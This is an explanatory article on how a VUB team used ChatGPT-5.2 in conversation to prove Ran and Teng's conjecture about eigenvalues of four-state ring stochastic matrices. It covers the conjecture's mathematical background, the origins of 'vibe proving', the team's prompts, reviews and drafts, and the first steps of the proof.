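# Vibe-proving: how a Brussels team used ChatGPT-5.2 to prove the Ran–Teng conjecture

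## The conjecture: which eigenvalues can a four-state cycle have?

Vibe-proving is the development of a mathematical proof through sustained conversation with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The word is modelled on "vibe-coding", which means producing software by describing it to such a model in ordinary language. In *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs*, Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues (2026) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) described how they worked with ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking), on a consumer subscription, to prove a 2024 conjecture about the eigenvalues of certain 4×4 matrices. They also published seven of the conversations and four successive drafts of the proof, so outsiders can check who contributed what.

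The mathematicians André Ran and Zhixuan Emily Teng proposed the conjecture. It concerns a random process that cycles through four states, and stating it requires only school algebra and a few definitions.

### Markov chains and complex eigenvalues

A Markov chain is a random process that moves in steps among a fixed set of states, where the probabilities for the next move depend only on the present state. These probabilities can be written in a square table, with the probability of moving from state i to state j in row i and column j. The entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1, which makes the table a row-stochastic matrix.

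A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix A if Av = λv for some column of numbers v, not all zero. Every row-stochastic matrix has the eigenvalue 1, because each row sums to 1 and so multiplying the matrix by a column of ones leaves that column unchanged. None of its eigenvalues is larger than 1 in absolute value. The eigenvalues other than 1 determine how the effect of the chain's starting state fades. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, for instance, one component of the difference between the current and long-run probabilities halves at every step.

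Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers a + ib, where i is the square root of −1. A complex number is a point in a plane, a units along and b units up, with a distance from zero and an angle. Multiplying by it stretches or shrinks by the distance and rotates by the angle. *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026) explains that a nonreal eigenvalue of a chain belongs to a component of the chain's behaviour that shrinks by a fixed factor and turns by a fixed angle at each step. This appears as an oscillation that dies out.

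Suppose a chain moves around a ring of four states. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to the next state, each with probability 0.5. The eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0.5 + 0.5i and 0.5 − 0.5i. The point 0.5 + 0.5i lies about 0.71 from zero at an angle of 45 degrees, so the oscillation should take eight steps to complete a full turn. If the chain starts in state 1, the probability of finding it there changes as follows.

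| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.266 | 0.25 |

The probability drops below its long-run value of 0.25, rises above it and returns, and each full oscillation reduces the swing to a sixteenth of its size. If the coin always fell tails, the chain would move one state round the ring at every step. The matrix would then have the eigenvalue i, which is at distance 1 from zero, so the oscillation would never fade.

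### From Kolmogorov to Karpelevich

In 1938 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked which complex numbers can be an eigenvalue of an n×n stochastic matrix. (Many papers, including Johnson and Paparella (2016), *A matricial view of the Karpelevič Theorem*, give the year as 1937. Munger, Nickerson and Paparella (2023), in *Demystifying the Karpelevič theorem*, suspect that the error goes back to a 1959 attribution by Gantmacher.) A number counts if at least one such matrix has it as an eigenvalue, whatever the matrix's other eigenvalues are. The set of all such numbers is the spectral region of the family of matrices, and for n×n stochastic matrices it is usually called the Karpelevich region, K<sub>n</sub>.

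Nikolai Dmitriev and Eugene Dynkin made the first large advance in 1946 by turning the question into geometry. A number λ belongs to K<sub>n</sub> exactly when some polygon with at most n corners, or a line segment, lands inside itself after multiplication by λ. For the coin-tossing ring, the polygon is the square with corners 1, i, −1 and −i. Multiplication by 0.5 + 0.5i turns it by 45 degrees and shrinks it, so that each corner lands on the midpoint of a side. A midpoint is half of one corner plus half of the next, and those two halves are the probabilities of staying and moving on. In general, each point of a polygon is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights for the image of one corner make up one row of the stochastic matrix.

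Dmitriev and Dynkin then worked out the regions for sizes two to five. They used what the Brussels team calls their trigonometric method, in which the unknowns are the angles of complex numbers instead of the matrix entries. For 2×2 matrices, the region is the real interval from −1 to 1. For 3×3 matrices, it is the triangle whose corners are the three cube roots of 1, plus the real segment from −1 to −1/2.

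In 1951, F. I. Karpelevich determined the region K<sub>n</sub> for every n. It touches the circle of radius 1 at the roots of unity of order up to n, the numbers that give 1 when raised to some whole power from 1 to n. Arcs join neighbouring contact points. For n = 4 these points are 1, i, −i, −1 and the two nonreal cube roots of 1. As Munger and colleagues recall, every eigenvalue a + ib of an n×n stochastic matrix satisfies a + |b| tan(π/n) ≤ 1. For n = 4 the tangent equals 1, so a + |b| ≤ 1, and the upper right edge of K<sub>4</sub> is the straight segment from 1 to i. The eigenvalue 0.5 + 0.5i of the coin-tossing ring is the midpoint of that segment.

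Karpelevich's theorem is known for being hard to read and even harder to check. Munger and colleagues call its statement long and complicated and its proof methods "at best, nebulous". In 1997 Hisashi Ito found a much shorter statement, with one polynomial equation for each arc, but he derived it from Karpelevich's version without proving it independently. A direct proof would have to show that the solutions of Ito's equations really occur as eigenvalues, that they form unbroken arcs between the right endpoints, and that no eigenvalues lie beyond those arcs. Johnson and Paparella had shown the first of these. Munger and colleagues showed part of the second and left the third open. When Ran and Teng wrote in 2024, researchers studying such regions could use Karpelevich's result but could not easily reuse his proof. In September 2026, Verbeken and Ginis, members of the same Brussels team, gave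 a self-contained proof in *A proof of the Karpelevič theorem via invariant polygons*.

### What changes when some transitions are forbidden

The Karpelevich region covers stochastic matrices that may have positive entries anywhere, but many models rule out some moves. A machine may have to pass through its stages in order, and in some models of chemical reaction cycles a molecule can change only into the next form in the cycle. The matrix then has zeros in fixed places. It is still stochastic, so its eigenvalues still lie in the Karpelevich region, but the theorem does not determine which points of the region are still possible, because some may be eigenvalues only of matrices that use the forbidden moves.

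In the ring, each state can only stay put or advance by one. In the polygon picture, the image of each corner must therefore lie on the line between that corner and the next, instead of anywhere inside the polygon.

Ran and Teng (2024), in *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in dimension three*, a paper in the *Electronic Journal of Linear Algebra*, carried out a full analysis of the 3×3 case for fixed patterns of zeros and added some remarks on 4×4 matrices. Their results cover the ring of three states, and a short calculation shows the kind of answer to expect. Let α, β and γ be the probabilities of staying put in the three states. The eigenvalues are the solutions of

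(λ − α)(λ − β)(λ − γ) = (1 − α)(1 − β)(1 − γ).

One solution is λ = 1. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic equation, and if its solutions are a complex pair a ± ib, the usual formulas for the sum and product of the roots give

a² + b² + 2a = αβ + βγ + γα.

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so adding 1 to both sides gives (a + 1)² + b² ≥ 1. Every nonreal eigenvalue therefore lies at least 1 away from −1, which cuts a circular piece out of the triangle of the unrestricted 3×3 problem. Equality holds when two of the three probabilities are zero, so the circular edge comes from rings in which at most one state permits waiting.

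With four states, the same division leaves a cubic equation. If it has a complex pair of roots, the third root is real, so the coefficients no longer directly give the pair's sum and product. The answer still follows a similar pattern.

### Conjecture 20

The four-state ring has four probabilities of staying put, α, β, γ and δ. Its matrix, with the present state on the left and the next state along the top, is

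| | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 | to state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | α | 1 − α | 0 | 0 |
| from state 2 | 0 | β | 1 − β | 0 |
| from state 3 | 0 | 0 | γ | 1 − γ |
| from state 4 | 1 − δ | 0 | 0 | δ |

From state 1 the chain can go only to states 1 and 2, from state 2 only to 2 and 3, and so on round to state 4, which leads back to 1. The coin-tossing ring is the case in which all four parameters equal one half. Real eigenvalues pose no difficulty: Vagenende, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Region of 4-Cycle Stochastic Matrices*, show in a few lines that they fill the whole interval from −1 to 1. The conjecture is about the nonreal ones. Ran and Teng defined the polynomial

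G(a, b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b²

and conjectured that, when all four parameters lie strictly between 0 and 1, every nonreal eigenvalue a + ib lies in K<sub>4</sub> and satisfies both a > 0 and G(a, b) > 0.

The point 0.2 + 0.5i passes the test. Here b² is 0.25 and the first bracket is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.49. Its square is 0.2401, and adding 0.08 and subtracting 0.25 gives G ≈ 0.070. The sum a + b is 0.7, so the point also lies on the correct side of the segment from 1 to i. A suitable ring is not hard to find numerically: α close to 0.864 and β = γ = δ close to 0.041. This chain tends to stay in one state and move quickly through the other three.

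For 0.1 + 0.3i the bracket is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.2, and G = 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.09 = −0.03. If the conjecture holds, no four-state ring has this eigenvalue. An unrestricted chain on four states can have it, however. Let the chain stay put with probability 0.3, advance by one with probability 0.4, jump two places with probability 0.2 and step back by one with probability 0.1. An always-advancing ring has the eigenvalue i, two places forward corresponds to i² = −1 and one step back to −i, so this mixture has the eigenvalue

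0.3 + 0.4i − 0.2 − 0.1i = 0.1 + 0.3i.

Its rows sum to 1 and it is a perfectly ordinary stochastic matrix. It uses jumps and backward steps, which the ring forbids.

In the upper half of the plane, the conjectured region is bounded on the right by the straight segment from 1 to i, on the left by the curve G = 0 from i to 0, and below by the real axis. The curve bulges to the right, reaching a = 1/6 at a height of about 0.55, and meets 0 at an angle of 60 degrees to the horizontal. The lower half of the region is a mirror image. Compared with K<sub>4</sub>, the ring's region lacks every nonreal point with a negative real part and the thin strip between the vertical axis and the curve. Points in that strip correspond to oscillations that both turn and fade quickly. At the excluded point 0.1 + 0.3i, for example, an oscillation would turn about 72 degrees per step and keep only 32 per cent of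 its swing each time.

Part of this picture was already secure. Ran and Teng had proved that the curve G = 0 consists of eigenvalues of the matrices with β = γ = δ = 0, in which the chain can wait only in state 1. The reason is visible in the algebra. For these matrices the eigenvalue equation is λ³(λ − α) = 1 − α, and for λ other than 1 it rearranges to

α = λ + 1/(λ² + λ + 1).

Since α is a probability, the right-hand side must be real. Setting its imaginary part to zero, with b not zero, gives |λ² + λ + 1|² = 2a + 1, and expanding this in terms of a and b gives G(a, b) = 0. The value α = 0.5 gives the point 0.12 + 0.81i on the curve. Some of the parameters in these matrices are zero, which puts them just outside the family in the conjecture, so Ran and Teng wrote a strict inequality. The Brussels team later allowed zeros and replaced "greater than" with "at least".

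Nobody had proved that the curve is a boundary. The special matrices with one waiting state trace it, but the family has four free parameters, and some other combination might have put an eigenvalue to the left of the curve. Ran and Teng had what Verbeken and colleagues describe as substantial numerical evidence against that possibility. A computer can find the eigenvalues of many sample rings, but it cannot check every ring, so it can miss a small exception.

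A related problem shows that the worry is justified. A stochastic matrix is doubly stochastic if its columns sum to 1 as well as its rows. In 1965 Hazel Perfect and Leon Mirsky conjectured that the eigenvalues of such matrices fill a simple region, a union of regular polygons. *New Results on the Doubly Stochastic Inverse Eigenvalue Problem* (Bouthat, 2026) reviews later work on the conjecture. It is true for sizes up to four, but Javad Mashreghi and Roland Rivard found in 2007 that it is false for size five. They used a one-parameter family of matrices whose eigenvalues leave the region only slightly, and only when the parameter is between about 0.471 and 0.549. For size six and above, the question was still open in May 2026.

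Conjecture 20 also only set limits on where the eigenvalues can be, without asserting that every point within those limits occurs as an eigenvalue. A full answer would need this converse too, and the Brussels team set out to prove it as well.

### A small problem in a field the team knew

This was a modest open problem. The general nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem asks which complete lists of n numbers can be the eigenvalues of an n×n matrix without negative entries. The survey *The NIEP* lists matrices with a prescribed pattern of zeros as one of many variants. Ran and Teng's conjecture concerns single eigenvalues, rather than complete lists, for one such pattern at one size. The candidate boundary already had an explicit formula, half of the work on it was done, and there was a classical method from 1946 for similar problems. The conjecture had been in print for about two years when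 it was proved. Verbeken and Ginis have since determined the region for rings of any length.

Members of the team had worked on questions of this type before they took this one to a chatbot. In February 2025 three of them, Vagenende, Verbeken and Guerry, posted *Eigenvalue regions and realising monotone stochastic matrices*. A stochastic matrix is monotone if starting from a higher state always makes high states more likely at the next step, a natural assumption for credit ratings or for social mobility between generations. They determined the eigenvalue region of monotone matrices up to size three and gave matrices that attain its points. They also proved that from size four on, the region for n×n monotone matrices lies inside the region for all stochastic matrices one size smaller. *Star-Convexity of the Eigenvalue Regions for Stochastic Matrices and Certain Subclasses*, which the same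 three posted in June 2025, examines whether such regions contain the line segment from each of their points to a common centre. The three knew Karpelevich's theorem and the methods of Dmitriev and Dynkin well enough to recognise when a model suggested a promising approach and when its details were wrong.

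## From casual chats to a proof plan

### Where the word came from

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described telling a model what he wanted, accepting its code without reading it closely and pasting error messages back into the chat. By autumn, people who write proofs with computers had adapted the phrase.

They mostly meant proofs that software checks. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. On 3 September, West (2025) reported in *Vibe Proving*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, that GPT-5 had completed a Lean proof that a certain function is infinitely differentiable. West had little experience with Lean. The model worked inside a code editor, where it made a small change, read Lean's response and tried again until no errors remained. West asked whether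 anything else mattered once Lean accepted the file and it contained no "sorry", the keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof. Martin Dvořák replied that for most purposes nothing did, as long as a person had checked the theorem and the definitions it depends on.

The name emerged in the same thread five days later. A user called Mr Proof had tried "vibe proofing" in an ordinary browser chat without Lean, the kind of chat the Brussels team later used. Mr Proof asked GPT to reduce a proposition to a few simpler unproved ones and then to do the same with those, but the model "just made up a load of stuff". Eric Wieser remarked that "vibe-proofing" sounds like protecting Lean against AI output and suggested "vibe proving", by analogy with vibe coding. West had already switched to that wording and renamed the thread. Rye Howard-Stone preferred "nanny-proving", since someone has to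 babysit the model.

On 30 November 2025 Vlad Tenev, co-founder of the AI company Harmonic, announced on X that vibe proving had arrived. Harmonic's system Aristotle had just produced a Lean proof for Problem 124 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025) started a discussion of the result on the Lean forum, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, where Thomas Bloom, who runs the collection, confirmed that the proof was correct but put the problem at the level of a mathematics competition. Erdős had posed two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao added that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Lean could verify the proof, but not that the statement was the one Erdős had in mind. Kevin Buzzard had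 made this point in West's thread, saying he would trust a machine to check a proof but not to check that the theorem states the right thing.

In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still used Lean to check proofs but added more conversation. Their agent combines Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code with a set of tools for Lean, and they call it "vibe proving" when mathematicians work with the agent interactively. In their example, a mathematician, a Lean specialist and the agent formalised the mathematician's recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which bound certain integrals. The two people wrote hints and edited a plan that listed the lemmas in order. In less than two weeks of intermittent work, they and the agent produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean. The agent added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems on its own initiative, and sometimes corrected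 a statement after finding that it was false.

### What the Brussels team meant by it

Verbeken and colleagues use the word differently. Their definition requires a sustained conversation "rather than one-shot outputs", but not a proof assistant. People checked their proof, which is written in ordinary mathematical prose. They discuss formal verification as an alternative, but they considered the engineering work it would have required outside the scope of the case study.

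They contrast this with programming, where the software has what they call a "runtime oracle", meaning a source of reliable answers. Someone who cannot read a program can still run it and see whether it does its job. Nobody can run a written proof, so a person has to check every step, and a single hidden gap can invalidate the argument.

Running a program does test it, but only on the cases someone has tried, much as Ran and Teng's numerical evidence covered only the rings they had sampled. *VibeContract* (2026), a paper on quality control for vibe coding, gives the example of a cash-machine program that GPT-5.2 Instant wrote from a one-line request. The code looks sensible, but it lets a user create an account with a negative or infinite balance or an invalid PIN. Someone who tried a few normal withdrawals would not notice. Parts of a proof can also be checked by computer. In the first of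 the published Brussels chats, ChatGPT checked some of the algebra in Python. Such a check can confirm that two long expressions agree, but not that the argument around them is sound.

The team did not coin "vibe-proving", although VUB's news item about the paper, *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*, introduces it as "what they call vibe-proving". In the paper, the team neither claims the word nor cites an earlier use. The looser meaning has since become common alongside the stricter one. *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* (2026), a Science Friday radio segment from March, applied the term to AI mathematics in general. Six months later, in the blog post *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture* (2026), the programmer Dan Abramov, a self-described "math noob", told how he had "vibed" a proof, which Lean had checked. A related term, "vibe reasoning", comes from *Vibe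 Reasoning*, in which Wu, Zhang and colleagues used it for a collaboration between people and models on a hard problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### A precursor with two copies of GPT-5

Others had also worked this way before. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) mentions that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a co-author got the proof of a lemma from ChatGPT that September, with Aaronson checking what the model proposed. Aaronson thought the two of them could have proved it without help "in a week or two". Liberti had similarly used ChatGPT to reconstruct a proof he had once seen and forgotten, and then rewrote the whole proof himself.

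Their own method automates this exchange. It uses two instances of GPT-5 that differ only in their instructions, both with access to Python:

1. The prover receives a theorem and writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language.
2. The verifier accepts the proof or rejects it. If it rejects the proof, it returns the place where the error occurs and evidence for the error.
3. The prover uses this to write a new version, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed number of times.
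4. Once the verifier accepts, the prover translates the proof into Lean.
5. A person compares the premises and the conclusion of the Lean version with the original theorem.
6. Lean checks the steps in between.

Le Duc and Liberti point out that passing all of these checks shows only that the Lean proof is correct. The prose proof it came from may still contain mistakes, because nobody compares the two line by line.

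With this protocol they reported solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and to almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But their version of 7 November 2025 opens with a warning not to take any of the proofs as correct yet, even though a second copy of the model had approved them. People had to do part of the translation into Lean, which took much longer than expected. The two researchers had started asking experts to check the arguments by hand and were still separating the correct proofs from the wrong ones.

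The Brussels team followed a similar cycle, which they call "generate, referee, repair". People moved the text between chats, decided which criticisms to accept and did the final check themselves, without Lean. The team mainly added documentation to the earlier work. They took a conjecture that other mathematicians had published, worked on it through an ordinary chat window and made a large part of the process public.

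### Casual tests and lost chats

Verbeken and colleagues started without a plan. They were "vibing", as they put it, trying ChatGPT-5.1 (Thinking) on problems from their own research area. They used its "extended" setting, which gives the model more time to reason before it answers. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, so these tests probably took place around the end of that year. For the Ran–Teng conjecture, the model suggested an approach that looked like it might work. "I had long suspected that ChatGPT could help me prove unsolved mathematical problems," Verbeken says in the university's news item, adding that the efficiency surprised him.

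They do not report how many other problems they tried or how those attempts went, so the case shows that such a conversation can lead to a proof, but not how often it does.

The team did all of this through a consumer subscription. Verbeken and colleagues don't name the plan or its price, but a reasonable guess is $20 a month, the US price at the time for ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's standard plan for individuals. They may instead have used the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month. Either price is small for a research project. By comparison, Liu and colleagues budgeted about $50 for a typical problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and about $1,000 for the hardest one.

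Because the first tests were casual, the team did not systematically save them. Once the approach looked viable, they began to keep records and moved to ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking). To make up for the missing records, they reconstructed the early prompts and reran them with the newer model, which produced Transcripts 1 and 2. Transcripts 3 to 7 come from the documented phase.

This matters for working out who had which idea first, because the most important idea, to work with angles, came from the part of the project that was lost. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Verbeken "co-constructed" the proof with both ChatGPT-5.1 and ChatGPT-5.2, so some of the model's contribution came from chats that nobody outside the team can read. A rerun can show that GPT-5.2 produces a certain plan in response to certain prompts, but not what GPT-5.1 produced or what the people had typed just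 before.

There are further reasons for caution:

- The team reconstructed the prompts, so their wording may differ from the original. Someone who already knows which approach succeeds can easily include a hint that was missing the first time.
- Chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt. Le Duc and Liberti recommend saving every valid proof for this reason, since the model may never produce it again. One rerun is one sample.
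- ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier chats when its memory setting is on. If it was on here, the newer model may have had access to the older one's ideas.

The links to the chats may also show when they were shared. The first eight characters of each link's identifier look like a timestamp in seconds since 1970. If so, Transcripts 3 to 7 were shared within about 75 seconds on 29 January 2026, and Transcripts 1 and 2 on 17 February. The chats themselves could be older. But if the team also held the rerun chats in February, it wrote the "first" prompts after the chat that gave the proof its final form.

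The paper is not entirely clear about whether the team mentioned the method of Dmitriev and Dynkin before ChatGPT proposed using angles. In one passage, the team gives ChatGPT the theorem, steers it towards that method and asks for a strategy. In the next, ChatGPT proposes a plan based on angles, and only the "next prompt" draws on the team's knowledge of the classical literature. Transcript 1 can settle the order for the rerun, but not for the original conversation. It is equally possible that GPT-5.1 suggested angles and the mathematicians recognised a method they knew, or that they mentioned the method and the model worked out the details.

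### The first prompt: a complete theorem to prove

Verbeken and colleagues organised the work around what they call two anchoring prompts. The first gave the model the exact statement to prove. They had supplied Ran and Teng's paper and explained what they had noticed about the right edge of the region, and from this came a theorem that goes further than Conjecture 20. In the notation used above, it consists of these claims:

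- Every nonreal eigenvalue a + ib of a four-state ring satisfies 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, a + |b| ≤ 1 and G(a, |b|) ≥ 0.
- Every point with b > 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ 1, a + b < 1 and G(a, b) ≥ 0 is an eigenvalue of some ring. The same holds for its mirror image below the real axis.
- Rings in which all four states have the same probability of staying put produce the segment from 1 to i.
- Rings in which only state 1 permits waiting produce the curve from i to 0.

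Much of this was already known. Karpelevich's bound a + |b| ≤ 1 also applies to rings. The team's observation was that rings also reach this edge. If all four states have the same probability α of staying put, the eigenvalue equation becomes

(λ − α)⁴ = (1 − α)⁴,

and one of its solutions is λ = α + (1 − α)i. As α goes from 0 to 1, this solution moves along the segment from i to 1. With α = 0.8, for example, the ring has the eigenvalue 0.8 + 0.2i. The forbidden moves therefore make no difference on this side of the region. On the other side, Ran and Teng had already found the curve and the matrices that produce it.

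That left two claims to prove. The core of the conjecture was that no ring has an eigenvalue to the left of the curve. The converse was that every point between the curve and the segment is an eigenvalue of some ring. The model received both claims, along with the exact shape of the region. Proving a precise and probably true statement is a much narrower task than finding the region's shape.

The prompt also allowed the probabilities of staying put to equal 1. This is harmless because a ring with such a probability has only real eigenvalues. If α = 1, for example, the eigenvalue equation reduces to (λ − 1)(λ − β)(λ − γ)(λ − δ) = 0, whose solutions 1, β, γ and δ are all real. The later drafts exclude the value 1 anyway, because the argument takes the logarithm of 1 − α.

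Verbeken and colleagues mostly attribute this theorem to the human team. They write that they "provided a target theorem statement", and they list its specification among the human contributions. But one sentence in their discussion counts the "characterization theorem" among the things the model supplied early on. The first version is more plausible because it appears more than once, and because the team reports having explained the new ingredient, the observation about the right edge, to ChatGPT.

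### The second prompt: a method from 1946

In the other anchoring prompt, the team asked for a strategy along the lines of Dmitriev and Dynkin. By the team's summary, this approach starts from the equations for an eigenvalue and combines them into a single equation between products. It then replaces the unknown matrix entries with the angles of complex numbers, which turns the problem into finding the largest or smallest value of a sum. Finally, it uses the shape of the function in that sum to locate the boundary.

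Dmitriev and Dynkin had applied this to chains without forbidden moves, so someone still had to adapt it to the ring. But the pointer ruled out most of the other approaches a researcher could have tried, such as solving the cubic equation for the eigenvalues directly or following the eigenvalues as the four parameters change.

ChatGPT returned a roadmap that applies the three steps to the ring. Multiplying the four eigenvalue equations shows that the product of the four differences between λ and the probabilities of staying put must equal the product of the four probabilities of moving on. Each difference is a complex number, and the four angles of these numbers must add up to one full turn. The remaining condition is that the values of a function F at these angles add up to zero. λ is then an eigenvalue of some ring exactly when a permitted choice of angles makes the sum zero, so the task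 is to find the range of values that the sum can take.

The roadmap used two classical inequalities for this, both about convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards. Jensen's inequality shows that the sum is smallest when all the angles are equal. Karamata's inequality covers the opposite extreme. If two lists of numbers have the same total and one is more spread out, the convex function's sum over that list is at least as large as its sum over the other. For example, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 2, 2 both add up to 8, but the squares of the first list add up to 28 and those of the second only to 16. Mathematicians say that the more spread-out list majorizes the other.

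The drafts that followed use Jensen's inequality to obtain the right edge of the region and Karamata's inequality to obtain the left. They therefore prove a + |b| ≤ 1 directly, without Karpelevich's theorem, which the team had used to set up the task.

### The review that found a fatal gap

The team then asked for a "hypercritical" review of the plan (Transcript 2). The review found a gap, which Verbeken and colleagues call fatal, in the majorization step on which the conjecture depended. Without that step, the plan could still establish the right edge, which was already known, but not that the curve G = 0 is a boundary.

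They identify the step but say only that the error concerned the "constrained" use of Karamata's inequality. The constraints suggest what went wrong. Each angle must be at least m, the angle of λ, and smaller than M, the angle of λ − 1. The angles are most spread out when three of them equal m and the fourth takes up the rest of the full turn. For some λ, this makes the fourth angle too large, so the most spread-out list is not available and the sum may have no maximum. All four published drafts handle this by treating two cases separately, depending on whether 3m + M is greater than 2π.

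A chatbot can thus find a serious flaw in its own plan, at least when someone asks for criticism in a separate conversation. Because Transcript 2 is also a rerun, it does not show whether GPT-5.1 or one of the mathematicians originally found the flaw. People can check an error that a review reports, but the experience of Le Duc and Liberti is a reminder that a review that reports none may have missed one.

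### Seven chats and four drafts

The table arranges the published chats and the drafts from the paper's appendix by stage of the work, as far as the team's descriptions allow. The chats are not always numbered in this order. For example, Transcript 6 deals with problems in the early drafts, while Transcript 4 belongs to the third draft.

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Transcript 1 (rerun) | States the target theorem, asks for a strategy and obtains the roadmap; includes algebra checks in Python |
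| Transcript 2 (rerun) | "Hypercritical" review; finds the gap in the majorization step |
| Version A, 5 pages | First full attempt at a proof |
| Transcript 3 | Reviews Version A and lists its gaps: the handling of angles, Lemma 2 and missing algebra |
| Version B, 5 pages | Light revision of Version A, with tidier notation and corrected cross-references |
| Transcript 6 | Separate review in a new chat; confirms the problems with angles and Lemma 2 and supports the repair |
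| Transcript 4 | Chat that corresponds to Version C |
| Version C, 6 pages | First draft that the team considers essentially complete |
| Transcript 5 | Reviews Lemma 4, the slowest part of the work, and checks the central factorisation |
| Transcript 7 | Rewrites the proof as a sequence of small claims with explicit dependencies |
| Version D, 13 pages | Final draft in the paper, with the algebra written out |

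Version D follows a format proposed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who recommended dividing proofs into short numbered steps so that a reader can check each one separately. This is partly why the final draft is more than twice as long as the first.

According to the paper's main text, Lemma 2 was repaired in Version B. In the appendix, however, Version B has the same proof of the lemma as Version A, and the repaired argument first appears in Version C. The printed drafts therefore don't fully show when each change was made.

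A larger gap comes at the beginning, because none of the seven descriptions mentions a chat in which Version A took shape. Transcript 1 ends with a roadmap and some checks, Transcript 2 reveals a fatal gap in the plan, and Transcript 3 is already a review of a complete five-page attempt. That attempt includes the two-case split that the majorization step needed, but the descriptions leave open whether ChatGPT or one of the mathematicians first proposed the split.

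## The argument, step by step

Version D, the last of the four drafts, covers rings in which each state's probability of staying put is at least 0 and less than 1. In it, Verbeken and colleagues prove the theorem from their first prompt: every nonreal eigenvalue a + ib satisfies 0 ≤ a < 1, a + |b| ≤ 1 and G(a, |b|) ≥ 0, and every nonreal point strictly between the two edges is an eigenvalue of some ring. The matrices have real entries, so nonreal eigenvalues come in pairs a ± ib. The proof therefore only has to deal with points above the real axis, and b is positive from here on. Angles are in radians, so a full turn is 2π (about 6.283), and logarithms are natural.

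The proof fixes a number λ and looks for a ring that has λ as an eigenvalue, whereas a textbook exercise would start with a matrix and compute its eigenvalues.

### One equation from four

Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the entries of the column v in the equation Av = λv. The first row of the ring's matrix gives αv₁ + (1 − α)v₂ = λv₁. Moving the v₁ terms to one side, and doing the same for the other rows, gives

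- (λ − α)v₁ = (1 − α)v₂
- (λ − β)v₂ = (1 − β)v₃
- (λ − γ)v₃ = (1 − γ)v₄
- (λ − δ)v₄ = (1 − δ)v₁

None of the four entries can be zero. If v₁ were zero, the first equation would make v₂ zero, because 1 − α is positive. The next two equations would then make v₃ and v₄ zero, but an eigenvector cannot be all zeros. The same reasoning works from any other starting entry. So we can multiply the four equations together and cancel v₁v₂v₃v₄ from both sides. This leaves the product of the four differences, from λ − α to λ − δ, equal to the product of the four factors from 1 − α to 1 − δ.

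For any nonreal λ that satisfies the product equation, the four row equations have a solution with v₁ = 1. The first three equations determine v₂, v₃ and v₄, and the fourth then holds automatically.

Version D now switches from the probabilities of staying put to the probabilities of moving on, t₁ = 1 − α, t₂ = 1 − β, t₃ = 1 − γ and t₄ = 1 − δ. Each is greater than 0 and at most 1. With z = λ − 1, the difference λ − α becomes z + t₁, and the equation reads

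(z + t₁)(z + t₂)(z + t₃)(z + t₄) = t₁t₂t₃t₄.

The right-hand side is a positive real number and the left-hand side is a product of four complex numbers. Two complex numbers are equal when their lengths and angles agree, so this equation is equivalent to one condition on lengths and one on angles.

### Angles in place of probabilities

As t grows from 0 to 1, the point z + t moves one unit to the right, from λ − 1 to λ, staying at height b above the real axis. Its angle from the positive real axis, measured at the origin, falls steadily from M, the angle of λ − 1, to m, the angle of λ. The angle never equals M because t cannot be 0, but it equals m when t = 1, which is the case of a state that never waits.

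Every angle u with m ≤ u < M therefore belongs to exactly one permitted t. The point z + t has horizontal coordinate a − 1 + t and height b, so school trigonometry gives

t = b cot u + 1 − a and |z + t| = b / sin u.

The four unknown probabilities can now make way for four unknown angles u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄.

Angles add when complex numbers are multiplied. Since the product in the equation is a positive real number, the four angles must add up to a whole number of full turns. Each lies strictly between 0 and π, so their total lies strictly between 0 and 4π, and the only possibility is

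u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ = 2π.

For the lengths, take logarithms of both sides and collect the terms that belong to each state. With F(u) = log |z + t| − log t, where t is the probability that belongs to the angle u, the condition becomes

F(u₁) + F(u₂) + F(u₃) + F(u₄) = 0.

λ is an eigenvalue of some ring exactly when there are four angles, each at least m and less than M, that satisfy both conditions (Lemma 1). The formula for t turns any such angles back into the probabilities of a ring.

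The first row equation gives v₂/v₁ = (z + t₁)/t₁, so u₁ is the angle of the turn from v₁ to v₂, and F(u₁) is the logarithm of the stretch. The two conditions hold because four such steps lead back to v₁, so the stretch factors must multiply to 1 and the turns must add up to a whole number of full circles. Verbeken and Ginis interpret the angles this way for rings of any length, and they later found the shorter formula F(u) = log(sin M / sin(M − u)).

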